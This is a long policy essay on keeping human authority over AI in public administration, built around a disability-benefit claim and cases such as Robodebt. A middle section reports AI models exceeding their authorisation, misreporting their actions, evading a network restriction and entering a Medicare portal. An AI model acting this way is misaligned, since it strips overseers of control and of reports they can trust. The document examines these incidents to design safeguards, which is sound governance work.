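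Engin and colleagues' proposal would give up fewer of AI's benefits, because they want people and software to work together and count it as a failure when a government declines a system that would clearly improve people's lives. The software could still alert an official to a report she had missed. The main drawback would be the staff time required. If deciding a claim properly took an hour, 100,000 claims would need about 60 officials working full time for a year. With fewer officials, applicants would wait longer. Engin and colleagues do not say how a government should weigh that delay against the principle. They may think it should not weigh them at all, since the core applies whatever the software can do.

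### Who draws the border?

Engin and colleagues rely on existing constitutional and human rights traditions to identify fundamental rights. They leave it to future research to specify the core's limits in welfare, immigration, criminal justice and child protection, where an agency would most need to know them. A general theory can reasonably leave these limits open, but until someone settles them, an agency that wants to automate a decision can argue that the decision lies outside the core.

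Other writers set different limits on AI's role. *To boldly go where AI must not go alone*, a paper on expert work, gives people authority at fixed stages of a procedure, on the grounds that they become complacent when their job is to watch a reliable machine for errors. Ryder (2026), in *The Engagement Credit Economy (ECE)*, keeps final authority with people but lets AI detect anomalies. In a benefits office, that could mean singling out applicants for suspicion, which Robertson would forbid.

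*The Interposition Problem*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, also uses the phrase "non-delegable core", but for what people should not delegate to their own AI agents. Its list includes medical decisions with irreversible effects, large financial commitments and legal filings. By that standard, the disability applicant could not have her own AI agent file the appeal against her refusal. Engin and colleagues' core restricts the agency that refused her, and would not obviously stop her from using an AI agent to appeal.

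## Which proposals would let AI act under human authority?

Robertson would keep software out of judgements about individuals, and Engin and colleagues would have an official present for every serious decision. Other proposals would let AI systems act if people set the terms beforehand and answer for them. Supporters of these proposals point to a weakness in case-by-case review.

Santoro calls reliance on a human reviewer the "oversight fallacy" because the reviewer often appears only at the end of the process. People attach accountability to the visible outcome, but much of the authority lies in design choices, such as how the system weighs one goal against another.

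His example is an imaginary city that buys one platform to coordinate traffic, energy, refuse collection, policing and budgets. Early results are good, so the city authorises an update that lets the system set its own intermediate goals. Over time, investment moves towards neighbourhoods that already do well. The system sends more police to areas with many recorded incidents, the extra officers record more incidents, and the system sends still more police. Nothing has malfunctioned and no single decision is clearly wrong. When residents complain, no elected official can fully explain how the system made its trade-offs.

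A reviewer who checked each patrol order might find nothing to correct, even though no elected official had decided how far efficiency should outweigh fairness. Santoro distinguishes such political failures from administrative ones, such as poor calibration. Laws often miss these early choices too. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) cites an MIT mapping project which found that regulators concentrate on deployment, operation and monitoring, when a design's effects can already be hard to undo.

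Late review can still be useful even if Santoro is right. The call workers in Allegheny County corrected many wrong scores. But they were checking scores against the facts of a case, and a reviewer doing that is unlikely to notice that the system is pursuing the wrong goal.

### Authorising a system before it acts

The alternative is delegated authority. Officials authorise a system's purpose and limits, specify when it must hand a matter to a person and who can suspend it, and answer for those choices. In *If human oversight fails, how can we build AI systems that don’t?*, Santoro likewise argues that the most important decisions come before anyone switches the system on. He proposes four kinds of guardrail, and the last column shows how they would apply to the disability benefit.

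| Guardrail | What officials settle in advance | Possible terms for the disability benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | What the system may optimise, and at what cost to other aims | Decide claims correctly; no target for savings or refusals |
| Data | What information it may use, and under what conditions | The form and medical evidence, but not the applicant's postcode |
| Deployment | When it may act alone and when a person takes over | Approve clear claims; pass on likely refusals and any claim that depends on "reliably" |
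| Retraining and monitoring | When staff must review, update or shut down the system | A named official suspends it if errors in a monthly sample exceed a set rate |

Under these terms, the system would have to pass the woman's claim to an official to decide, because her condition varies. The agency would save staff time on easy approvals. If the system wrongly treated her claim as clear, she would get the money.

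The power to suspend an AI system needs particular care. Nextgov's *The government is buying AI faster than it is assigning authority* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that a system can pass legal review and meet every purchasing requirement, then develop problems when conditions change. Suppose hospitals adopt a new layout for consultants' reports and the software starts misreading them. The official who notices must know whether she can stop the system herself or has to wait for a committee, and who will decide the claims that arrive in the meantime.

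Britain's Social Security Act 1998 already contains part of this idea. It lets a computer make benefit decisions while an official is responsible for its operation. Written terms would also give a court or parliament something to examine. If a minister has approved software that treats a wrongful refusal as no worse than a wrongful payment, a committee can ask her to defend that choice. Ministers may dislike written terms for the same reason, since a vague rule lets them leave such choices to junior staff.

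Advance authorisation covers only what officials foresaw when they gave it. In the imaginary city, officials lost control when they allowed the system to choose its own intermediate goals. A benefits agency could guard against this by requiring fresh approval for any update that changes the system's objectives or limits. This would delay improvements, and staff would have to check whether an apparently minor update had changed how the system applies the rules.

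### Three scales and their thresholds

Officials also need a way to decide how much supervision each delegation requires. Zeynep Engin, the first author of the Non-Delegable Core papers, offers one. Engin (2025), in *Human-AI Governance (HAIG)*, objects that labels such as "human in the loop" put systems into fixed categories, although the same model may give information in one office and effectively decide cases in another. She replaces the labels with three continuous scales:

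- Decision authority is about who decides.
- Process autonomy is about how much the system does without human involvement.
- Accountability configuration is about who answers for the outcome.

A system can be high on one scale and low on another. Many financial firms, for example, let fraud-detection software work largely by itself but tightly restrict what it may decide. An agency can also give automated work back to people. Several online platforms brought back human moderators after automated moderation wrongly flagged posts and damaged users' trust.

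Movement along the scales is gradual, but Engin identifies four main thresholds at which the old safeguards stop being enough.

| Threshold | What changes | What the agency then needs |
|---|---|---|
| Verification to delegation | People check a sample instead of every output | Sound sampling, and triggers for a full review |
| Process to outcome | People trust the system for its tested results, though they cannot fully follow how it works | Tests of accuracy and bias, and of how changed facts alter a result |
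| Information to authority | The system goes from informing decisions to making them | Clear limits, audits and effective human intervention |
| Individual to collective | Several systems interact | Tests of their combined behaviour |

She adds three secondary thresholds: where supervision becomes indirect, where a system becomes visible enough to need the public's trust, and where routine operations begin to shape strategy.

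The first threshold in the table shows what an agency gains and loses by delegating. Suppose software decides 100,000 claims and auditors check a random 400. If they find 20 errors, the estimated error rate is 5 per cent, give or take about two percentage points, precise enough to help decide whether to keep the system. But if one claim in a hundred involves a rare illness that the software misreads half the time, the sample will contain only about four such claims and two errors, so nobody is likely to spot the pattern. The agency would have to sample rare illnesses separately, and everyone outside the sample would still depend on an appeal to correct a mistake.

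The process-to-outcome threshold is more contentious. In *Human Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, Jordan (2026) holds that in critical fields, people need to understand how a system reaches its conclusions, not only whether its output looks right. Good test results can justify a hospital's confidence in software that reads scans, but they don't give a refused applicant a reason she can dispute. An agency that crossed this threshold for refusals, judging them only by results, would therefore weaken her appeal even if the software became more accurate.

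Engin describes her framework as conceptual and says its main limitation is the lack of long-term evidence from real deployments. Nobody has yet developed reliable measures of the three scales, so two auditors could place the same system differently. The accountability scale runs from human-dominant to AI-dominant, which is hard to reconcile with the later argument by Engin and colleagues that software cannot bear responsibility. The scale makes sense as a warning sign that people are ceasing to answer for outcomes, but its AI-dominant end does not describe a legitimate arrangement, because it would fail the test for an accountable human.

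### Letting citizens set the limits

So far, the people who authorise the system have been officials. But officials have no special expertise in questions of values, such as how many wrongful payments to accept to prevent one wrongful refusal. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) proposes six Democracy Levels that show how much power an agency or company has handed to a democratic process, such as an election or a panel of citizens chosen by lot. The right-hand column applies these levels to a rule about people whose condition varies from week to week.

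| Level | Citizens' power | The rule on variable conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agency writes it |
| 1 | Inform | A panel gives advice, which the agency interprets as it likes |
| 2 | Specify | The panel writes the rule, which takes effect unless the agency amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Bind | The agency must adopt the panel's rule if it is feasible |
| 4 | Initiate | A new panel also meets automatically, for example when refusals rise by a tenth |
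| 5 | Govern the process | Democratic bodies also decide when and how panels meet |

Most experiments by AI companies are near the bottom of the scale. Anthropic asked a roughly representative group of Americans to propose and rate principles for an AI model, then used them to train a research version. One of the principles later helped train a released model. Ovadya and colleagues place the experiment at Level 1 because Anthropic had not committed itself to any procedure for accepting or rejecting the results. Meta's Oversight Board reaches Level 4 when it rules on individual posts, but its policy opinions are only advice, and Meta didn't design the board to represent its users.

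A higher level is not always better, because an agency that binds itself to the decisions of an uninformed or unrepresentative panel may have to adopt a bad rule. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also assess how well a process works, whether the authority can keep its promise, and whether the public trusts the result. They think the case for sharing power is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who cannot easily avoid it and the stakes justify the effort. Disability rules meet those conditions, because an applicant cannot take her claim to a competing agency.

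Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, would apply a similar idea to the AI models themselves. Some companies train their models with a "constitution", a document that sets out the values and directives a model should follow. Frazier objects that no formal democratic oversight shaped the one for Anthropic's Claude, although the government is adopting such models. He proposes a People's AI Constitution Council:

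1. A random but representative group of 100 Americans serves for two years, after a three-month briefing on AI.
2. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public with at least 100,000 signatures submit constitutions.
3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that evaluates AI, analyses the submissions and how models behave under each.
4. The Council selects three constitutions, which normally last two years. CAISI can reconvene it if AI's capabilities outgrow them.
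5. A company must train its model on one of the three to qualify for federal contracts.

Companies could refuse and give up the contracts, though Frazier expects few to do so. The Council would only choose from a list, which makes the task manageable for people new to the subject but gives considerable influence to those who write the options and the briefing. CAISI would have no vote, but it would vet the training material, evaluate the candidates and suggest amendments.

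A hundred people are also a small sample. If 45 per cent of Americans would support a certain constitution after the same briefing, a purely random group of 100 would still have a majority for it about 13 per cent of the time. Selecting members to match the population by age, region and so on could reduce that risk but not remove it.

Even a Council that chose well would decide little about the disability claim. A constitution might require a model to be honest and treat people fairly, but it wouldn't settle what "reliably" means for someone who can walk on Monday but not on Tuesday, whereas a panel on the benefit rules could.

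### Are randomly chosen citizens accountable?

A Council member would have no obvious forum, in Bovens's sense, to answer to. She would face no voters and would leave office after two years whatever she had done. Frazier's outline includes no procedure for penalising a careless vote. Ovadya and colleagues measure a different kind of accountability, which is whether outside watchdogs can check that an authority ran the process properly and kept its promises. Their measure does not cover the citizens' reasons for voting as they did.

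The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019) that after weeks of briefings, members of a citizens' panel no longer think as the rest of the public does. Making the panel's decisions binding therefore requires everyone else to defer blindly to people they did not choose and cannot remove. Hélène Landemore, who defends assemblies chosen by lot in *Open Democracy* (2020), doubts that elections secure much accountability either. She would rely instead on openness, rotation and the public's power to put matters to a vote.

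Juries are a partial precedent for Frazier's Council. Jurors generally cannot be punished for their verdict, which protects them from pressure. Council members would need similar protection, since their choice could affect large contracts. But a judge supervises the jury, and a convicted defendant can appeal to judges who give reasons. The Council could have similar checks if it published its reasons and a court or legislature could send back a choice made by an improper process.

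For civic continuity, Level 2 has an advantage over higher levels because an identifiable official remains accountable for the rule that citizens write. She must either let it stand or change it through a procedure fixed in advance, and she can answer to parliament for either choice. However, this also lets her overrule the citizens. At Level 3, their decision is safer from interference, but the official can fairly say that it wasn't hers. The Democracy Levels describe how much power citizens have, and an agency would still have to decide who answers for the use of that power.

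### An agent with 10,000 steps a day

An official can recognise and take over the decision on a claim, but an AI agent can influence the outcome through many smaller steps. Suppose the benefits agency tells an agent to clear a backlog of disability claims. The agent requests hospital records, follows up with consultants, merges duplicate files, books assessments and writes to applicants, taking 10,000 steps a day. An official who spent only ten seconds approving each step would need almost 28 hours to approve one day's steps.

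*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a Data & Society primer by Passi and Singh, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to explain why the official would struggle even with more time. An agent given a goal has room to choose how to pursue it, and a small mistake can spread through several connected systems. To avoid turning users into scapegoats, Passi and Singh want builders to make an agent's work easier to inspect and steer, and deployers to give users the time, authority and resources to intervene.

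Officials could sort the steps by their effect. The agent might be allowed to read records freely, and to write to hospitals or correct a file as long as staff could reverse the change. A person would make any decision that would end, reduce or seriously delay a claim.

Those steps are hard to recognise. Many agencies close a claim when the applicant fails to send evidence in time. An AI agent told to clear a backlog might request more evidence, since each missed deadline closes a claim. A woman who was in hospital when the letter came would get no money, even though the agent never issued a refusal. Limits must therefore refer to what happens to the applicant, whatever the step is called in the software. Engin's threshold between operations and strategy also applies here, because thousands of permitted requests can add up to a stricter benefits policy that no minister approved. Somebody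 has to monitor how many claims end this way and why.

### What the EU and Canada would add

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the provider must make it possible for people to understand, override and stop the agent. Advance authorisation would add a named official who answers for the agent's purpose and limits. Engin wants Article 14 to vary with her thresholds instead of applying uniformly. The article already requires measures that fit the risk and the system's autonomy, so it is closer to her proposal than she suggests. Her thresholds would be most useful for identifying when an agency needs to change its existing measures, such as when staff stop reading every letter and begin checking a sample.

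Canada's directive is stricter about the decision itself. If the disability benefit falls into Level III or IV, a person has to make the final decision, even to approve a claim. The authorisation described earlier would meet this requirement for the refusals that officials decide, but not for the claims that the software approves alone. The directive would probably not require anyone to approve the agent's letters to hospitals.

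Unlike limits alone, the Canadian rule involves a person in refusals, who may notice that the limits don't fit a particular applicant. The rule protects less against a badly chosen objective, because the official may see only files that the system has already shaped. A legislature that required both the rule and limits would pay for more staff time, but the two would guard against different mistakes.

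### If the system does not stay within its limits

Delegating to an employee works partly because she usually understands what she may not do and reports honestly on what she has done. If an AI agent does neither, the official who set its limits has formal authority over it but no real control.

This objection gained some support on 28 September 2026, when OpenAI confirmed that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it carried on without asking permission or failed to report accurately what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes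 relied on external tools when that was unsafe.

The problem was partly a side effect of an improvement in the model. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to stop before finishing a task, and that Jain said it was difficult to balance persistence with staying in scope. An agent that keeps trying when a hospital doesn't reply is useful to a benefits agency, but the same persistence is dangerous after the hospital has refused access.

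These reports rely on OpenAI's account of its own tests and give no failure rates, so they cannot show how often an agent in a benefits office would exceed its limits. They do show that a leading developer could not assume its newest model would obey limits. The decision also shows that testing can catch the problem before release, at least when the developer is willing to give up a launch because of it.

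Narrower permissions would remove some of the danger. If the agency's database accepts closures only from an official's account that the agent cannot access, the agent cannot close a claim. The agency could also block outside tools, cap the number of letters sent each day, and delay changes by an hour. It should take its records from its own systems, not from the agent's reports, so that false reports are easier to detect.

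But an agent can do harm with actions it is allowed to take, as the evidence requests show. Barriers can also have gaps. On 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was supposed to work offline during training, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint, monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. At 10,000 steps a day, the benefits agent would take about 1,000 steps in that time. An agent this fast needs automatic stops and changes that staff can undo, as well as an official with the power to suspend it.

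Tighter limits also send more work back to people. If the agent has to refer one step in 50, the official receives 200 referrals a day. She had three minutes for each file when she reviewed 140 a day, so she would have less time for each referral. The agency could hire more staff or give the agent simpler work, but either would reduce the savings that made delegation attractive.

An agency could test an agent by giving it tasks that are easier to finish by breaking a rule. If the agent passed 500 such tests without a breach, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, an agent handling 100 similar tasks a day would break a rule roughly every other day. The agency might tolerate this if each breach only sent out a duplicate letter, but not if it cost someone their income.

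Delegating work to an AI agent is easiest to defend when controls outside the model enforce the agent's limits and staff can reverse the results. If the agent breaches those limits, the official who set them can explain why she chose them and why she trusted the agent to keep to them. But the builder may be the only one who can find out why the agent breached them, so a tribunal would need the power to question both the official and the builder.

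## Which institutions could enforce human authority, and how?

Suppose the woman with the disability claims her benefit in Britain. Software recommends refusal, and an official signs after three minutes. The refusal is wrong, because the form records that she can walk 200 metres but not that she then has to lie down for the afternoon. Nobody in the department knows about the mistake, so any correction depends on her challenging the decision.

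She has a month to ask the department to reconsider. Another official reviews the decision, perhaps using the same summary, and confirms the refusal. She then appeals, free of charge, to a tribunal where a judge usually sits with a doctor and someone with experience of disability. They ask what happens after the 200 metres and award the benefit, and the department pays the arrears.

The tribunal only had to decide whether she qualified, which it could do from her own evidence without asking about the software. She has her money, but nobody has found out why the department was wrong. Other people whose forms leave out the same fact still go without the benefit unless they appeal too.

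To get the system examined, she would have to start again with another body. She could complain to the Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, that no person had meaningfully reviewed an automated decision. She could also ask a court to review the department's practice, or ask her MP to refer the matter to the Parliamentary Ombudsman. Whichever body took the case would need to know what happened in those three minutes.

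### A record of the three minutes

An official who decides 140 claims a day won't remember a particular claim months later, and any reasons she writes then will tend to fit the result. The agency's software would therefore have to capture most of the record while she works.

| What to record | Possible entry for this claim | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Output shown | "Refuse", a score of 36, a four-line summary and the software version | Whether the summary left anything out |
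| Evidence consulted | Claim form open for 50 seconds; consultant's report never opened | Whether she decided from the evidence or from the summary |
| Time spent | 2 minutes 50 seconds, on a day with 140 files | Whether she could have decided properly |
| Reasons | The software's draft, unchanged | Whose reasons they are |
| Decider | Her name and grade; may award the benefit, but must justify any departure in writing | Whether the person who signed had the power to decide |

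This record is better evidence of rubber-stamping than of careful review. If the official never opened the consultant's report, she cannot have weighed it, but if she did open it, she still may not have read it closely. If managers start ranking staff by minutes per file, officials will learn to leave files open, so agencies should use these records for appeals and audits but not for performance reviews.

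Governments often fail to keep such records even when no AI is involved. The Australian National Audit Office recently examined how three federal departments handled freedom of information requests. One had consulted its minister's office on 82 of 197 sampled requests. According to IDM's *Federal FOI Administration Fails Pro-Disclosure Test*, the departments' records were too poor for the auditors to tell whether advice from ministers' offices had changed any decision. Auditors would have the same difficulty telling whether a software recommendation had changed an official's mind.

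The agency also has to keep the record long enough. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which might cover a prompt appeal, but a fault that affects thousands of people can go unnoticed for years.

### The agency may not hold the evidence

An agency can record what its official did more easily than what the software did. Piernot's *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* describes an AI-assisted decision as a chain of models, data sources, services and business rules that different organisations often control. The organisation with the legal duty to explain the result may hold only part of the evidence. Its logs often record an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the prompt, the documents the system retrieved and the thresholds it applied.

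Suppose that in May the software company rewrites the prompt that tells the model how to summarise medical reports. The official's screen looks the same, but the summaries no longer mention fatigue. In November a judge asks the department why. The department still has the consultant's report and the summary, but the software company has overwritten the old prompt and the model's developer has withdrawn the version of the model used at the time. The judge therefore won't find out, even if everyone answers honestly.

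The agency can best prevent this before it buys the system. The contract can require the supplier to log every change, preserve the prompts and thresholds, and answer a tribunal's questions. It can also require a working copy of each version, so that an expert can run the claim again with one fact changed. That could be expensive, and a small agency may not be able to persuade a large developer to keep an old model running. As a fallback, a legislature could bar an agency from relying on an output if it cannot show how that output arose, and require it to decide the claim again without it.

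### Five kinds of institution

No single institution can both find the fault and put everything right.

| Institution | Trigger | Access to evidence | Sanction or remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and tribunals | Somebody brings a case | Can order disclosure and question witnesses | Reverse decisions, award compensation, declare a practice unlawful | Slow; the agency can settle before a ruling |
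| Data protection and AI regulators | A complaint or their own inquiry | Can demand documents and inspect systems | Fines; orders to stop | Short of money and technical staff |
| Auditors | Their own programme of work | Legal right to public bodies' records | Published criticism | Cannot order a change |
| Legislatures | Members decide to act, often after a scandal | Hearings and requests for documents | Publicity, budgets, new laws | Party loyalty; little power over people abroad |
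| Public buyers | A tender, renewal or breach of contract | Whatever the contract provides | Withhold payment, end the contract, exclude the supplier | May be at fault themselves, or dependent on the supplier |

### What Robodebt took

Most of these institutions dealt with Robodebt, Australia's automated debt scheme, over more than ten years. The scheme began in 2015, although government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the law did not allow officials to calculate debts by averaging a person's annual income.

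In 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, held in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal to a higher authority and kept sending notices. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way to learn of them. The individual remedy worked, as it did for the woman in Britain, but it did not stop the scheme.

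Two women then sued in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. After Madeleine Masterton brought her case in 2019, the government recalculated her debt as zero, which left little for the court to decide. In November 2019 the government consented to a declaration that Deanna Amato's debt was invalid, and it stopped relying on averaging alone. A class action followed and ended in a settlement worth about A$1.8 billion in refunds, cancelled debts and compensation. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

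The litigation got people their money, but the government settled, so ministers and senior officials did not have to explain themselves at a trial. It took a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, to make them do so. Its July 2023 report called the scheme a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", according to The Canberra Times' *NACC won't investigate robodebt referrals*.

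A royal commission can make findings against people but cannot punish them. The Robodebt royal commission referred six public officials to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate. IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports that one reason was that it could not impose a sanction either. The Public Service Commission could examine officials' conduct, and eventually found that 12 current and former officials had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Agency heads could reprimand, fine or demote those who still worked for them, but not those who had left.

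After an outside review, the anti-corruption body did investigate. It heard 39 witnesses in private and published a 445-page report in March 2026. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises the secrecy of the hearings. Another opinion piece, On Line Opinion's *Australia’s anti-corruption commissions have gone too far*, says that the body found only two of the people referred to it to be corrupt and that no prosecution followed.

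By Bovens's definition of accountability, the royal commission obtained the explanation and passed judgement, but the consequences depended on bodies that each had limited powers or a reason to leave the matter to someone else. Robodebt would probably have been easiest to stop at the tribunal in 2017. If the law had required the tribunal to publish its Robodebt rulings, and the government to appeal against them or apply them to everyone in the same position, the scheme might have ended two years earlier. The royal commission also proposed a national body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but IDM noted in 2024 that the government had not set one up.

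### Regulators and their fines

Regulators can act without waiting for somebody to sue. Under the GDPR, national authorities can fine an organisation up to €20 million or 4 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on automated decisions. The AI Act's maximum is €35 million or 7 per cent for banned uses of AI, and €15 million or 3 per cent for breaching the duties on high-risk systems, which include human oversight. The EU has postponed those duties until at least December 2027, so regulators cannot yet fine anyone for ignoring them. No fine under the AI Act appears to have been made public.

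Fines under the GDPR for automated decisions have been far below the maximum. In 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined the delivery company Foodinho €5 million, partly because software could block couriers' accounts and the company gave them no proper way to reach a person. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining why software refused credit cards to customers with good credit.

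A fine works less well against a benefits agency. Both EU laws let each country decide whether regulators may fine public bodies, and Germany's data protection law generally rules such fines out. The Dutch authority did fine the national tax administration €2.75 million in 2021 for misusing data about parents' nationality in handling childcare benefits. The money went from one part of the state to another, and the parents had to seek compensation separately. An order to stop using the software, which the GDPR also allows, would probably worry an agency more, because the agency would then have to find people to decide the claims.

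The AI Act lets regulators demand a provider's technical documentation and, under certain conditions, its source code, but they need engineers who can understand this evidence. Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reports that Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI. The chair of one of them, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, told Parliament in February 2026 that its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, equivalent to a 35 per cent cut. She thought discrimination law was largely adequate and that funding was the greatest obstacle. If she is right, raising the maximum fine would achieve little, because organisations that don't expect to be investigated have no reason to fear it.

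### Auditors look without waiting for a complaint

Auditors choose what to examine, so they can find a fault that no applicant has noticed. The Netherlands Court of Audit looked at nine government algorithms in 2022 and found that only three met its basic requirements. An auditor with a benefits agency's decision records could find patterns that no single appeal would reveal, such as how often officials refused a claim without opening the medical evidence, and whether they did so more often on busy days.

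But an audit office cannot order the agency to reopen a claim, and it may not return for years. Its findings matter if a legislature, court or newspaper takes them up.

### A parliament questions OpenAI

On 18 June 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model searching for answers during a test got into a portal of non-public statistics belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model accessed no personal health records. The company learnt of it in August and told the government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

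On 6 October a parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney. He apologised and accepted that the company should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He said OpenAI would in future notify people even when it had only partial information, and would welcome a legal duty to report such incidents. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* notes that OpenAI had by then told the New South Wales government about another intrusion within 48 hours.

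The hearing produced a public explanation less than a month after the email, whereas Robodebt's victims waited years for one. But the committee learned mostly what OpenAI chose to tell it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, and a parliament has little power to compel someone who stays abroad. The committee also could not fine anyone. The government said it was considering whether to make reporting mandatory and whether the breach had broken Australian law.

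Under a reporting duty, regulators would not have to rely on a company's goodwill to learn of a problem, although a company can only report what it has noticed. Officials could still be slow to act on a report. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) later found delays on the government's side too, in emails and texts from Canberra. A committee chaired by a member of the governing party may find it easier to question a foreign company than the government's own ministers.

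### Buyers can walk away, sometimes

A public buyer can, without any new law, refuse to buy a system that does not keep a proper decision record. It can also exclude a supplier from future contracts. An Australian case unrelated to AI shows how much revenue this can put at risk. After a review found that the accounting firm KPMG had mishandled a whistleblower's claims about the misuse of confidential information, the firm agreed not to bid for new federal work until February 2027. Federal work was worth A$207.1 million, or 9.5 per cent of the firm's revenue, in its 2026 financial year, according to The Straits Times' *Review finds KPMG Australia mishandled whistleblower claims, pause on government work extended*. The reviewer wanted proof that KPMG's reforms were changing behaviour before the firm could bid again.

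Excluding a supplier is easier when a rival can take over the work. If one company's software holds every open claim, the company knows that ending its contract may delay payments to thousands of people. Buyers also act in their own interests. An agency that wants fewer successful claims won't end a contract because the software refuses too many. The Pentagon used its power as a buyer against Anthropic because the company had kept two restrictions on its model.

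### The Joint Committee's plan for Britain

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a committee of MPs and peers, proposed a new AI law and regulator to fill some of these gaps. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), concludes that technology companies are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those organisations are often less able to prevent harm. Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like* summarises some of the legal reasons. The Human Rights Act applies only to public authorities, the Equality Act may not reach a developer that sells only to other businesses, and a developer can exclude its liability by contract.

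According to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026), the committee said that a "human in the loop" is not enough by itself and that the person must have the information and independence to scrutinise the result properly. Independence would help an official whose manager counts how often she departs from the software's recommendations. The committee wants ministers to set this requirement in regulations under existing data protection law, which they could do without waiting for an AI Act. The regulations would also have to cover the time allowed for each review, or three-minute reviews could continue.

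Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists the powers the new regulator would have:

- test AI systems, and approve high-risk ones before anyone supplies or uses them
- block a system with unacceptable risks, or order its withdrawal
- publish mandatory codes of practice and penalise those who break them
- order remedies in individual cases without prohibitive costs for the people affected.

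The committee would also ban some uses of AI and the development of very powerful systems that might escape human control. Developers of powerful models would have to submit them to the AI Security Institute, a government body that now relies on developers' cooperation.

The disability applicant can already get her money through a tribunal. The new regulator could let her raise the question the tribunal never had to consider, and could make the software company answer it. The regulator would also need the power to make the department reopen similar cases, to help other applicants whose forms have the same gap.

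The existing regulators who gave evidence preferred a body to coordinate them over a single new regulator, because AI in a hospital and AI in a bank raise different problems. The Information Commissioner's Office did not consider the challenges to privacy "insurmountable under the current legislation". Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, also warn that a single regulator might lack specialist knowledge and apply the same approach everywhere. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which no developed country would leave without a dedicated regulator. Her comparison supports testing before release, but a medicine stays the same after approval, while a supplier can change an AI model overnight. A central team of engineers whom every regulator could call on might meet much of the need behind both the single regulator and the coordinating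 body.

The government was due to reply by 14 November. Privacy International complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline passed without any commitments, and the government does not seem to have published a reply by the end of the month. It has similarly delayed legislation on the most powerful models, which it promised in July 2024. Some 20 months later, it had produced neither a bill nor a consultation, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King’s Speech*.

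### The White House accord

The United States chose a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force.

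The accord deals directly with the companies that build the models, which the Joint Committee thinks British law largely fails to do, and it took effect without years of drafting. But a company that breaks its word faces no penalty under the accord. If the company also chooses and pays its auditor, it is choosing who holds it to account. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might be able to act against a company that misled consumers about keeping its promises, though this would enforce them only indirectly. The accord gives a benefit applicant no right to an explanation or a remedy, whereas the Joint Committee's regulator could order one.

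### Making named managers answer

Most of these sanctions fall on organisations. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and now covers most financial firms, also places duties on the people who run them. Parliament created it after senior bankers avoided blame for the financial crisis by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions.

Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval, and the firm must write down what she is responsible for. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, the regulator can act against her if it proves that she did not take the steps that could reasonably be expected of someone in her position. She may delegate work, but only to an appropriate person, and she must oversee it effectively. The regulator can fine her or ban her from the industry.

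In 2023, for example, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the British bank TSB, £81,620 over the bank's 2018 move to a new computer platform, which left many customers unable to use their accounts properly. A company in the same group had run the project, and Abarca had relied on its assurances without doing enough to find out whether the company was ready. He had a duty to question the supplier, and the position to do so, but he was not expected to check the code himself.

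A benefits agency could have a similar arrangement. One senior official's statement of responsibilities would cover the claims software, the score at which it recommends refusal and the power to suspend it. If the agency wrongly refused thousands of people, an outside body would ask what the official had done to test and monitor the software. Canada already makes a senior official responsible for each system, but that official answers within the government.

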